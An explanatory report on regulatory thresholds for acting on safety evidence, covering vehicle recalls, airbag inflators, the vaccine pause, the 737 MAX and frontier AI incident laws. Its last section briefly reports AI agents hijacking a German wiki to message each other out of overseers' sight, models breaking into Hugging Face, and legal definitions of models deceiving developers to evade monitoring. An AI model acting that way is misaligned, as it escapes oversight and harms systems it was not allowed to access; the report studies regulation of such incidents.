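The pitman arm, a steering part, could snap on 1959 and 1960 Cadillacs and leave the driver unable to steer. GM sold 26,424 replacement arms for those cars, about six times as many as it sold for the two model years before or the two after. But in roughly 24 billion miles, nobody had documented an injury or death from a broken pitman arm. GM argued that the arms broke only during parking and slow turns. Its expert predicted two injuries and a less than 1% chance of a death over the remaining life of the cars.

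The government still won *United States v. General Motors Corporation* in the D.C. Circuit in 1977. Two of the three judges held that the high replacement sales, failures on the road and loss of control were enough to prove an unreasonable risk, even if no one had been hurt.

The third judge, Harold Leventhal, thought that GM should have a chance to prove the failures harmless, but he found its evidence poor. The expert had estimated the chance that a failure would cause an accident from GM's own complaint file, in which two of 64 confirmed failures had done so. Owners had bought about 22,000 more replacement arms than sales in the neighbouring years would suggest. If most of those replaced broken arms, the file held roughly 0.3% of the failures, and GM had not tried to show that the ones in the file were typical.

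Leventhal also said that when experts disagree about whether something is possible, a single real case of it has special significance. Engineers for GM and the government disagreed about whether an arm could break under lower stress. The government had found a driver, Karen Arbuckle, whose steering failed during a turn at 10 to 15 miles per hour. Leventhal was replying to GM, which had dismissed her case as only one incident.

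### Why 4,000 complaints were not enough

In 1983 the government sued GM over the brakes of its 1980 X-cars, a family of compact cars. NHTSA believed that their rear wheels locked too early, which can make a car spin. GM had sold about 1.1 million of them, and by early 1985 NHTSA had received more than 4,000 complaints, equal to 0.36% of the cars. That was nearly twice the share of wheels in the statistician's estimate. When the trial began, over 300 of the complaints mentioned injuries or deaths.

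The government lost *United States v. General Motors Corp* (1987) in the US District Court for the District of Columbia. The judge held that the complaints did not establish failures in the sense of the Wheels case. A broken wheel is obviously a failure, but any car will skid if its driver brakes too hard for the road. The X-car drivers could describe how they lost control, but they couldn't tell whether the brakes, the tyres, the slope or their own steering had caused it.

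Vehicle tests were the most important evidence. NHTSA found that on high-traction asphalt, the rear wheels locked first in 35% of the X-cars it tested and 92% of competing cars. On the most slippery surface, the figures were 25% and 58%. Near the end of the trial, a senior NHTSA official admitted that the agency had no engineering explanation for the complaints.

GM also compared accident rates using two federal databases and records from ten states. The X-cars did no worse than similar cars and usually did better, including in skidding accidents. The government reasonably objected that accidents caused by early locking were rare and would be hard to detect among the many caused by drivers. If early locking causes 1% of skidding accidents in ordinary cars, and X-cars have three times as many of these, their total would rise by only 2%, which a small difference in who drives the cars could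 hide. The judge acknowledged that the data might not be sensitive enough, but accepted them as support for the tests. Without the tests, the accident data would have been weak evidence that the brakes had no fault.

Publicity made the complaint count harder to interpret. NHTSA had found 266 complaints by the time it opened its formal investigation in 1981. In January 1983 it gave television networks film of an X-car skidding, and by August it had more than 2,000 complaints. GM blamed the publicity for most of the outcry. But GM had already received about 700 complaints before the film came out, and the judge conceded that the reason for this unusually high early rate might never be known.

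The judge also held that a loss of control is not always an unreasonable risk. A court should consider how severe the harm is, how often it occurs compared with other vehicles, how much it would cost to reduce, and whether the remedy would create new dangers. NHTSA wanted GM to shift more of the braking to the front wheels, which could have caused some crashes while preventing others. On a slippery road, an X-car travelling at 30 miles per hour needed 84 feet to stop with its front wheels locked, compared with 67 feet with its rear wheels locked.

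Even so, the judge thought the government had been justified in suing. The complaints were a good reason to look for a fault, but they couldn't make up for the failure to find evidence of one.

### Seven ruptures among 51 million inflators

An airbag inflator is a metal canister that fills the bag with gas in a crash. Some inflators designed by ARC Automotive have burst and thrown metal fragments at the people in the car. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in July 2015 after two ruptures, one in a Chrysler minivan and one in a Kia. It asked ARC for a recall in April 2023, after seven inflators had ruptured in vehicles on US roads. The investigation had taken 2,845 days by then, compared with the 485 days that NHTSA's targets allow for the two stages of an investigation.

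Fortune's *The feds wants to force a Tennessee company to recall 52 million* (2023) puts the proposed recall at 52 million inflators. NHTSA later revised this to about 51 million, in 49 million vehicles from 13 carmakers. Seven ruptures among 51 million inflators is a rate of one in 7.3 million. The exact 95% confidence interval for a count of seven runs from 2.8 to 14.4, so the rate could be anywhere from one in 18 million to one in 3.5 million.

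However, an inflator can rupture only when its airbag deploys, and most airbags never do. The rate per deployment is more informative, but it depends on the share of inflators that have deployed. The next table shows this rate for three hypothetical shares.

| Share of inflators that have deployed | Deployments | Estimated rate of rupture | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 million | 1 in 146,000 | 1 in 362,000 to 1 in 71,000 |
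| 5% | 2.55 million | 1 in 364,000 | 1 in 906,000 to 1 in 177,000 |
| 10% | 5.1 million | 1 in 729,000 | 1 in 1.8 million to 1 in 354,000 |

The risk to any one driver is tiny in every row. Across the whole group, if as many inflators deploy in future as have deployed already and the rate stays the same, the best estimate is seven more ruptures, with a 95% forecast range of one to 17.

The count of seven may also be too low. During the investigation, NHTSA began ordering companies to report alleged inflator ruptures, so it probably knows of most recent ones but could have missed some earlier ones.

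NHTSA set out its case for a recall in the Federal Register (2024). ARC joined parts of the inflator by friction welding, which leaves excess metal along the weld. If a piece of this metal comes loose and blocks the gas's only exit, pressure builds until the inflator bursts. In other cases the weld was too weak. All five ARC plants that made the inflators used this process, and so did Delphi, which built about 11 million of them under licence. The proposed recall covers inflators made from 2000 until June 2018, when ARC finished installing automated cameras on its production lines to inspect them.

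ARC Automotive (2023) rejected the request for a full recall in a letter that May, maintaining that no defect existed and that NHTSA was relying on a hypothesis rather than technical conclusions, as Fortune reported. Its argument that the ruptures had no common cause has some merit, because a blocked hole and a weak weld are different failures, and NHTSA's own risk matrix counts incidents together only if the parts fail in a similar way. Both failures can come from the same welding process, but that doesn't show that the process went wrong equally often in five plants over 18 years. I expect a court would find ARC's argument more persuasive as a reason to narrow the recall than as proof that the inflators are safe.

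The carmakers' objection is weaker. Several pointed out that none of the millions of inflators in their vehicles had ruptured, according to CBT News' *NHTSA investigates defective airbag inflators in 49 million vehicles as potential recall*. But at the average rate, a carmaker with three million of the inflators would expect only 0.4 ruptures and have a 66% chance of none. It would need about 22 million inflators without a rupture to show, by the rule of three, that its rate was below the average. Seven ruptures can involve at most seven of the 13 carmakers, so at least six would have no ruptures even if every inflator carried the same risk.

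The Wheels test doesn't settle the dispute. If 5% of the inflators have deployed, the estimated share of wheels that failed was nearly 700 times the share of deployments that ended in a rupture. But an airbag is meant to protect people in a crash, and an inflator that kills them has failed in the worst possible way. The court's other consideration, the failure rate of comparable parts, would probably help NHTSA if other companies' inflators almost never rupture.

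In December 2024 NHTSA decided to investigate further and send new information requests to ARC, the carmakers and the companies that build airbag modules, according to Fortune's *US hits pause massive recall nearly 50 million automobile air bag inflators* (2024). The agency has not announced a final decision since.

NHTSA moved much faster on a different inflator with a similar number of ruptures. It knew of twelve ruptures of Chinese-made DTN inflators, which had killed ten people and severely injured two (NHTSA, 2026). It published its initial decision on April 6, 2026 and ordered a recall on April 29. Sidley's *NHTSA Issues the First Defect Recall Order in Decades* (2026) describes how unusual the order was. DTN's main response was that the inflators might be counterfeit, which NHTSA addresses in its *Final decision air bag inflator marked DTN60DB*. News 12's *Deadly replacement air bags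 may not show up in VIN recall searches* (2026) reports eleven deaths and three severe injuries by September.

Twelve ruptures are not much stronger evidence than seven, so the count alone can't explain the difference in speed. The DTN ruptures were far deadlier. Unknown importers had probably brought the DTN inflators in illegally, and banning their sale cost the car industry little. Recalling the ARC inflators would mean replacing parts in 49 million vehicles over the objections of most of the industry.

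### Tesla and Avride

NHTSA closed its first investigation of Tesla's Autopilot in January 2017 without finding a defect, in the same report that contained the flawed Autosteer statistics. It opened another in August 2021, after 11 crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot or its cruise control hit vehicles at emergency scenes. The crashes injured 17 people and killed one. About 765,000 cars had the system, so the crashes were rare, but they had an obvious pattern. NHTSA moved to an engineering analysis in June 2022.

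By then the question had become whether Autopilot did enough to keep drivers attentive. Tesla could say it had told drivers in its manual to watch the road, much as GM had said it told owners in its manual not to overload their trucks. Under the Wheels test, that is no defence if the manufacturer could foresee the misuse. In December 2023 Tesla recalled just over two million cars to add warnings and controls through a software update, although it did not agree with NHTSA's analysis.

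NHTSA had reviewed 956 crashes by the time it closed the investigation in April 2024, and had identified at least 13 fatal ones in which foreseeable driver misuse seemed to have played a part. It immediately opened a recall query because cars with the new software had continued to crash. The additional evidence had strengthened the case for a recall but had not shown whether the new software would work as a remedy.

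The case of Avride, a developer of automated cars, was much smaller, with 16 crashes and one minor injury. NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2026, and Avride recalled 223 vehicles in August.

| | ARC inflators | Tesla Autopilot | Avride |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | Seven ruptures on US roads | 11 crashes at the opening, 956 reviewed by the end | 16 crashes |
| Harm | At least seven people injured and one killed in the US | At least 13 fatal crashes | One minor injury |
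| Products covered | 51 million inflators | Two million cars | 223 vehicles |
| Time from opening to recall | No recall after more than 11 years | 28 months | Three months |

The Avride case had the mildest harm and the fastest recall. It makes more sense to score a case like this by the injury the fault could cause than by the injury that occurred, because a car that hits things at low speed may later hit a person at a higher speed. If NHTSA had scored only the injury that occurred, it could not have rated the case higher than yellow on the general risk matrix.

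The 16 crashes are also a large number for 223 vehicles, though they don't establish that Avride's cars crash more than others. Waymo's driverless cars had 7.4 crashes of all kinds per million miles in the IIHS data. At that rate, a fleet would have 16 crashes in about 2.2 million miles, or 9,700 miles per vehicle for a fleet of 223. If Avride's cars had driven much farther than that, and these were all of their crashes, their crash rate was lower than Waymo's. A recall doesn't require showing that a company's cars crash more than others.

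The size of a recall probably affects whether a company agrees to it as much as the evidence does. A company with a small fleet can fix all its cars quickly and has little reason to spend years in a dispute with its regulator. Waymo likewise filed its school bus recall within two months of the start of the investigation. These recalls show what companies will accept, which may be much less than what NHTSA could prove in court.

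### Approval before use

US carmakers certify their own vehicles, so NHTSA usually has to find problems after the cars are on the road. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, by contrast, a company must first get government authorisation by showing that its cars can drive themselves safely and legally. The Act's safety principles must aim for a standard at least as high as that of "careful and competent human drivers". This is stricter than matching the average crash rate, which includes crashes by drunk and distracted drivers.

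The government can later suspend or withdraw an authorisation, and the Act also creates inspectors who investigate incidents to learn from them rather than to assign blame. After three crashes, a British regulator could ask whether the cars still meet the standard they had to meet to be authorised, without first proving a defect in the American sense. It could check the crashes against the company's original safety case. If the company had claimed that its cars always stop for a pedestrian on a crossing, one well-documented failure to stop would contradict that claim, however many miles the fleet had driven.

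The British system is still unproven in practice, since the government planned to bring it fully into force only in 2027. Prior approval also requires evidence of safety when a company has driven the fewest miles. A regulator that approves cars based on simulations and track tests may find it awkward to suspend them a few months later, because doing so would call its own judgment into question.

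## The costs of acting too early and too late

A regulator that suspends a safe robotaxi service takes away people's rides for nothing, and one that leaves a dangerous service running lets it hurt people. It can't rule out both mistakes, but it can work out how sure it needs to be before it acts. Let p be the probability that the system is dangerous, C the cost of acting against a system that turns out to be safe, and L the cost of leaving a dangerous one alone. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, and doing nothing has an expected cost of p × L. Acting is therefore better when

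p × L > (1 − p) × C

which rearranges to

p > C / (C + L)

If L is nine times C, the regulator should act once p is above 10%.

The rule comes from medicine, where Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, applied it to patients with uncertain diagnoses. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, write the threshold as 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. This is the same formula, with B in place of L and H in place of C. Because B is a net benefit, L should include only the harm the action would prevent, minus whatever the action costs even when the system is dangerous.

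The threshold therefore depends on the action. The costs in the next table are hypothetical, in multiples of the cost of an unnecessary investigation.

| Action | Cost if the fleet is safe (C) | Net harm prevented if it is dangerous (L) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for information | 0.1 | 10 | 1% |
| Investigation | 1 | 30 | 3% |
| Ban on driving at night | 5 | 50 | 9% |
| Two-week suspension | 4 | 20 | 17% |
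| One-year suspension | 100 | 90 | 53% |

An information request prevents harm only through the actions it leads to, but it imposes so small a burden that a 1% chance of danger justifies it. A lower chance of danger justifies the two-week suspension than the one-year suspension because companies often find and fix a fault within weeks, so much of the harm a suspension can prevent comes early. A long suspension can also do lasting damage, for instance if the company lays off its staff. A step remains a small burden only if the regulator actually reverses it when the evidence turns out well.

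The probability and the harm have to refer to the same danger. Under the open-minded prior, the fleet with two deaths in 20 million miles had an 88% chance of being worse than human drivers but only a 29% chance of being more than three times as deadly. If L is the harm done by a fleet that deadly, the regulator should compare 29% with the thresholds. A 29% chance would justify every action in the table except the one-year suspension.

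### What a 95% standard assumes

A regulator that acts only when it is at least 95% sure of danger treats a needless action as 19 times as bad as a missed danger, because the break-even probability is 19 / (19 + 1), or 95%. Few people would defend that ratio when the action is only a request for logs.

More often, "95%" refers to a significance test that gives a false alarm for at most 5% of safe systems. Such a test doesn't limit how often dangerous systems are missed. With 20 million miles of data, the test that required two deaths had a 2% chance of a false alarm, but it would miss 86% of fleets three times as deadly as human drivers. A regulator that asked for logs after the first death would catch 48% of such fleets, but would also ask for logs from 20% of ordinary ones. That is probably the better rule for a request that takes the company a few days' work, but it would be a terrible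 rule for a one-year suspension.

### When more data is worth the wait

Pauker and Kassirer's method has two thresholds because a doctor can also order a test. The doctor should neither treat nor test below the lower threshold, test only between the two, and treat without testing above the upper one.

Suppose C is 1 and L is 9, and the company's logs will arrive in a month. If the fleet is dangerous, it will do 1 unit of its 9 units of harm in that month. The logs will reveal 80% of dangerous fleets and wrongly implicate 5% of safe ones. Waiting then costs 1 + 0.2 × 8 = 2.6 if the fleet is dangerous and 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 if it is safe. The expected costs are:

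- doing nothing: 9p
- acting now: 1 − p
- waiting for the logs: 2.6p + 0.05(1 − p)

Waiting has the lowest expected loss when p is between 0.8% and 27%. At 10%, the expected loss is 0.9 for both doing nothing and acting now, and about 0.3 for waiting. The range is narrower if waiting is more dangerous or the data are worse.

| Harm done during the wait, if dangerous | Share of dangerous fleets the data reveal | Wait if p is between |
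|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0.8% and 27% |
| 5 | 80% | 1.5% and 14% |
| 1 | 20% | 3% and 11% |

Growth in use greatly increases the harm done during a long wait but hardly affects a short one. If use doubles every six months, a dangerous system does 6% more harm in a one-month wait than it would without growth, and 2.2 times as much in a one-year wait. If use doubles every three months, it does 5.4 times as much in a one-year wait. But growth can also bring evidence sooner. A regulator that needs another 50 million miles of data should expect the same number of injuries whether those miles are driven in a month or a year. Growth makes waiting more harmful when the evidence takes a fixed time to arrive, such as a laboratory result or a court ruling.

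A regulator can sometimes suspend a system and still get the data it needs. Logs and crash reconstructions are available whether or not the cars are running, so the regulator only has to weigh a few weeks of lost service against the harm a dangerous system would do in that time. But if the regulator needs data from more miles of driving, a suspension prevents that data from being collected.

### Six blood clots

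On April 13, 2021, the CDC and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates US medicines, recommended pausing use of Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine. They cited six cases of a rare clot in the veins of the brain, combined with low blood platelets, after more than 6.8 million doses (CDC and FDA, 2021). That is 0.9 cases per million doses, with an exact 95% interval of 0.3 to 1.9.

All six cases were in women aged 18 to 48, whose symptoms began 6 to 13 days after vaccination. Doctors in Europe had recently reported similar cases after AstraZeneca's vaccine, which works in a similar way. The agencies also needed to alert doctors quickly because heparin, the usual treatment for clots, could be dangerous for these patients. And Americans had two other vaccines with no reported cases, so a pause was less harmful than it would have been without an alternative.

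Evidence continued to accumulate during the pause. By April 21 the agencies had confirmed 15 cases of the wider clotting syndrome in 7.98 million doses (MacNeil, Su and colleagues, 2021, *Updated Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices*). Three of the patients had died and four were still in intensive care. The rate among women aged 18 to 49 was 7 per million doses, far above the rate for all recipients.

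On April 23 the CDC's advisory committee voted 10 to 4 to resume vaccination for all adults, with a warning. Its models estimated that using the vaccine for six months at half the earlier pace would prevent 586 to 1,435 deaths and cause 26 cases of the syndrome. The four members who voted no wanted a stronger warning for women under 50.

We can use the same models to roughly estimate how many deaths the pause caused. Ten days of vaccination at the full earlier pace would have delivered about 1.1 million doses. If nobody made up those doses, and deaths prevented are proportional to doses, the pause led to 60 to 160 deaths and prevented about three clotting cases. The true number of deaths was probably much lower, since people could get the vaccine late or choose another one, but preventing three clotting cases would not have justified much of a delay.

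The better argument for the pause is that on April 13 nobody knew how many cases there would be. The CDC estimated that vaccinating a million women aged 18 to 49 would prevent six COVID deaths in the following month. Seven clotting cases among them would mean between one and three deaths, depending on how many of the patients in intensive care survived. If the clots had been two to four times as common, the vaccine would have been a bad choice for these women, at least by that measure. The missing data could therefore have changed the decision, so it was worth collecting. It's less clear that the agencies had to stop vaccinating everyone to get it. They could have warned doctors and paused vaccination only for younger women, the group in which all six cases had occurred.

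The pause also affected public trust. MacNeil and colleagues report that willingness to take this vaccine fell from 49% to 19%. The evidence on willingness to take COVID-19 vaccines in general conflicted. In one poll, 40% of people said they were more likely to get vaccinated than a month before. In another survey, about half of the unvaccinated said the pause had made them less likely to accept any brand.

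### The Boeing 737 MAX

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia on October 29, 2018, killing all 189 people on board. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) soon knew that a faulty sensor had led MCAS, flight control software, to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. On November 7 it ordered airlines to remind pilots how to respond, but the order did not name MCAS. The FAA also decided that Boeing would have to change the design.

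On December 3 the FAA estimated that without that change the MAX would have more than 15 fatal crashes over the fleet's life, killing over 2,900 people, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying and expected a fix by July 2019. On March 10 of that year an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed, killing 157 people.

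Peter DeFazio, the committee's chairman, accused the FAA of having "rolled the dice" with passengers' lives, according to Roll Call's *FAA review predicted fatalities after first Boeing 737 Max crash* (2019). The FAA's administrator replied that the agency had made the estimate to decide how quickly to require a fix, FlightGlobal reported. Boeing said its own analysis agreed with the FAA's.

The estimate of 15 crashes covers an eventual fleet of 4,800 aircraft over about 30 years, which works out to one crash per 9,600 aircraft-years. Boeing had delivered only 387 aircraft by the second crash. If we assume an average of 400 in service over the eight months until July, they would fly for about 270 aircraft-years, and the chance of a crash before the fix would be about 3%. (It would be 2% with the 45-year fleet life that Good Morning America reported.) At 193 deaths per crash, the FAA's figures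 imply about five expected deaths during the wait.

Those figures depended on the assumption that only one crew in 100 would fail to respond correctly. If one in ten failed, the chance of a crash before July would be 24%, and the expected deaths would be over 50. There was some reason to worry that crews would fail more often, because one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator, compared with the four seconds in FAA guidance, and had judged the result catastrophic. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about this.

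The FAA could also have checked its estimate against the MAX's record. The plane entered service in May 2017, and about 240 were flying by the Lion Air crash. If Boeing delivered them at a steady pace, they had flown for roughly 170 aircraft-years. One crash in that time is more than 50 times the rate the FAA predicted after its reminder to pilots. A single crash gives only a rough estimate, and the exact 95% interval extends down to one per 6,700 aircraft-years, which isn't far from the FAA's figure. But if the observed rate is taken as the best estimate, the reminder had to prevent about 98% of such crashes for the FAA's prediction to hold. If it prevented none, the expected number of further crashes by July was 1.6.

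The second crash doesn't prove that the decision was wrong, since events with a 3% chance do happen. The decision looks poor mainly because the FAA had little reason to trust the 3% estimate, and because it had already decided that the design needed to change and wasn't waiting for evidence that might have changed its mind. Waiting spared airlines the cost of a grounding, but Boeing kept delivering aircraft with the fault, nearly 150 between the two crashes. Grounding the aircraft would have caused few deaths, since most passengers would have flown on other airliners.

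A grounding would have been expensive, though, and probably longer than expected. In November 2018 a Boeing official told pilots that the software changes might take about six weeks. After the FAA later grounded the aircraft, engineers found further problems, including one in the wiring. The FAA did not recertify the MAX until November 2020, HSToday reported. A regulator that estimates C from the manufacturer's timetable will often set it too low.

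For three days after the Ethiopian crash, the FAA let the 737 Max keep flying while China, Britain, Germany and many others grounded it. On March 12 the FAA announced that its review provided "no basis to order grounding the aircraft." It grounded the aircraft the next day, after seeing that the two flights had followed similar paths and that a part from the wreckage was in the position in which MCAS can activate. The inspector general, quoted by Phelps in *DOT’s Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max*, was more sympathetic, noting that the first raw data lacked detail and that some information suggested MCAS might not be involved. But the evidence that changed the FAA's decision was going to arrive within days whether or not the aircraft flew, so a short grounding would have done little harm.

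The inspector general found that the FAA had followed its process, but the process relied on guidance more than a decade old and lacked data on how pilots react in emergencies. He recommended that the agency document how it decides whether to ground a fleet. According to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*, a National Academies panel called for substantial changes to the method, although the FAA declined to discuss the December 2018 estimate with the panel. When an incident over Portland in January 2024 raised doubts about another version of the MAX, the FAA grounded 171 aircraft within hours.

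### When the fleet is safer than human drivers

Suspending a robotaxi service sends many riders back to human drivers, which can lead to more injuries if the service is safer than those drivers. Grounding an airliner carries less of this risk because most passengers switch to other airliners.

In the IIHS study, Waymo's driverless cars had 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. By late November 2026, Waymo was driving about 6 million miles a week. If people drove all of those miles instead, there would be about 17 more such crashes a week, or 6 × (4.06 − 1.28).

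If regulators suspended robotaxis, people wouldn't drive all the miles the robotaxis would have driven. Robotaxis travel empty between rides, and Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* cites a report that Waymo's cars spend nearly 15% more time empty than Uber and Lyft cars do. Some passengers would walk, take a bus or stay at home instead.

| Share of the suspended miles that people drive instead | Change in crashes per week |
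|---|---|
| 100% | 17 more |
| 70% | 9 more |
| 50% | 4 or 5 more |
| 32% | No change |
| 20% | 3 fewer |

Waymo's rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower than that of human drivers, so a full suspension would leave the number of these crashes unchanged if people drove 19% of Waymo's miles instead. They would probably drive more than a third, so the suspension would most likely add crashes. This estimate applies rates from the years up to 2024, on roads other than freeways, to today's larger service, and it can't be extended to deaths.

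The software fault that made Waymo's cars pass stopped school buses was in wide use for about nine weeks and 30 million miles, and Waymo reported no collisions from it. By the rule of three, the expected number of collisions over that period could still have been as high as three. Based on Waymo's figures, human drivers would have had about six more crashes with serious injury or death than Waymo's cars over the same distance. So even under that pessimistic estimate, suspending the whole service in autumn 2025 would probably have led to more serious injuries than it prevented, provided that people drove most of the miles instead.

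This doesn't excuse leaving the fault alone, because the regulator had other options. Djulbegovic and colleagues derive a second threshold for cases where the disease is certain and the only doubt is whether treatment is worthwhile. Applied to a known fault, their rule is to act if

M > H / e

where M is the harm the fault will do if nobody acts, H is the harm the action itself does, and e is the share of M that it prevents. Suppose that keeping Waymo's cars away from schools while buses are running would remove 3% of their miles and prevent 90% of the violations. At today's mileage, H is at most 0.5 crashes a week, so the limit is worthwhile if the fault does more harm than 0.56 ordinary crashes a week. A full suspension would need a fault that does as much harm as 17. This is a strong argument for targeted limits whenever the regulator knows where the fault occurs and the company can reliably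 keep its cars away.

Some safety officials put more weight on the average crash rate. GHSA's *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often* (2026), a statement from the association of state highway safety offices, warns against "overreactions caused by a single viral video" and asks for progress rather than perfection. The warning is fair when applied to suspensions, but it fails as an argument against fixing a known fault, because the fleet should then be compared with the same fleet without the fault, which would be safer still. If human drivers were the only comparison, a company could leave any number of dangerous faults in place as long as its average crash rate stayed below theirs.

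The average also doesn't show who gets hurt. A child stepping off a school bus gains little from a passenger's safer ride across town and never agreed to the risk. Children don't consent to human drivers either, and they benefit if robotaxis hit fewer pedestrians overall, but the law protects children getting off a school bus from human drivers, and a regulator can reasonably refuse to trade that protection for fewer crashes elsewhere. The vaccine decision involved a similar trade. Limiting the vaccine to people over 50 would have avoided 24 of the 26 expected clotting cases, but the models predicted at least 500 more COVID deaths. Much of that difference presumably came from herd immunity, so younger women would have borne most of the clot risk partly for other people's benefit. Unlike pedestrians, who can't opt out of meeting a robotaxi, these women could at least read the warning and choose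 another vaccine.

Streetsblog USA objects to using human drivers as the baseline, calling "safer than humans" an unlivable standard. It points out that the IIHS study leaves out harms such as blocked emergency vehicles and added traffic, and that public transit is far safer than driving. If a city could move most robotaxi passengers onto buses and trains, a suspension might reduce crashes, as the lower rows of the table suggest. But a regulator deciding whether to suspend robotaxis next week has to rely on existing transit service.

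Concern for public trust can support either acting early or waiting. If a company's car kills a child because of a widely known fault, people may reject automated cars altogether, and acting too late will then have led to deaths that those cars would have prevented. But a suspension can also frighten people away, as the vaccine polls suggest. Nobody can estimate these effects well, so they are a weak reason to override a large difference in expected injuries, though they could settle a close decision.

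Suspending an entire fleet can be right even if it seems safer than human drivers. The regulator may not know what triggers the fault, so it can't choose a targeted limit, or the fault may be able to affect many cars at once. The company may also have withheld information, as the California DMV believed Cruise had, which gives the regulator less reason to believe that the fleet is safer.

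## Incident rules for frontier AI developers

NHTSA could investigate Waymo after a single crash because US law already let it demand a company's records and, if necessary, order a recall. The laws on frontier AI are newer, and most of them cover an earlier step, when developers report to a government. If a law requires these reports but doesn't specify what evidence should start an investigation, an agency could receive every report on time and never investigate any of them.

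### What developers must report

California's law is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53. New York's is the RAISE Act, whose final text is the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). Both apply to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and both require them to report a "critical safety incident", which is any of the following:

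- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm. The laws define this as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
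- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to elicit it doesn't count.

The EU's AI Act has separate incident rules for different kinds of AI. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are roughly the most capable ones. In both cases, a serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with Article 55, adds serious cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it.

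| Rule | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | A national market surveillance authority, or the European Commission's AI Office for some systems | 15 days; 10 after a death; two for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
| AI Act, Article 55 | The AI Office | "Without undue delay" |
| EU Code of Practice | The AI Office | Two days for critical infrastructure, five for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other harms |
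| SB 53 | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
| RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both states also require the developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after they discover it. New York's 72 hours can start earlier, once the developer knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. A company that spends a month debating whether its model really deceived it could argue in California that it hasn't discovered an incident yet, but that argument would be much harder to make in New York.

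Article 55 sets no deadline in days, so it can be hard to tell whether a report is late. In spring 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to pass messages to each other. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that the Commission confirmed OpenAI had filed a report about the incident but would not disclose when.

Even complete reporting under the state laws would not produce an incident rate, because the forms don't have to ask how much the model was used. They must ask for the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved the company's internal use of the model. Both states also keep the reports out of public records and will publish only anonymised annual summaries, California from 2027 and New York from 2028.

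### What the authorities may do next

The European Commission's *Article 73*, as amended up to July 2026, comes closest to containing a trigger for regulatory action. It requires a company that reports a serious incident to investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. Before informing the authorities, the company may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This would help when companies update systems after an incident, because investigators could still examine the version that failed. Once informed, the authority has seven days to take "appropriate measures", which can include a recall under the EU's product safety rules if the risk is serious.

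The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the duty to report as an early warning system for harmful patterns. But Article 73 applies to a frontier developer only if it provides a high-risk system, and a general-purpose chatbot usually isn't one.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to investigate general-purpose models, order corrective measures and impose fines (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Act arranges these powers in steps. The Commission can request documents and information. If those are insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model. If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, and it can also restrict or withdraw a model. A formal alert to the AI Office from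 a panel of independent scientists is a recognised reason to start this process.

Even when these conditions are met, every step is optional. The Commission doesn't have to investigate, however many incidents occur or however severe one is. Staffing may also limit how often it investigates. In the Commission's AI Office, 40 of 140 staff work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

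Under California's SB 53, the state's Office of Emergency Services must review each developer's incident report and may pass it to the governor, the legislature or other agencies. The law gives the office no power to demand logs, inspect a model or take one out of service. The attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation, but the violation would be a failure to report or to follow the company's own safety framework, not the incident itself.

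New York's office must also review reports. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a legal alert from the law firm Wiley, the maximum penalties are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and the office can make rules requiring further information after a critical safety incident. New York could use that power to ask for test records and usage figures, which would bring it closer to a real investigation process.

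### Federal proposals and the White House accord

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Two days later, members of both parties in Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act. According to RadarFirst, a company that sells incident-management software, the bill would require some large developers to have risk-management frameworks, independent audits and continuing assessments, and to report serious safety incidents. Its reporting thresholds and deadlines could still change after it was introduced. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced the same day, would let federal officials intervene in an emergency and would require developers to keep the technical ability to slow or shut down certain powerful systems.

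UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026) quotes a warning that badly designed rules could discourage companies from reporting voluntarily. Companies would have even more reason not to report if doing so could lead to an emergency order.

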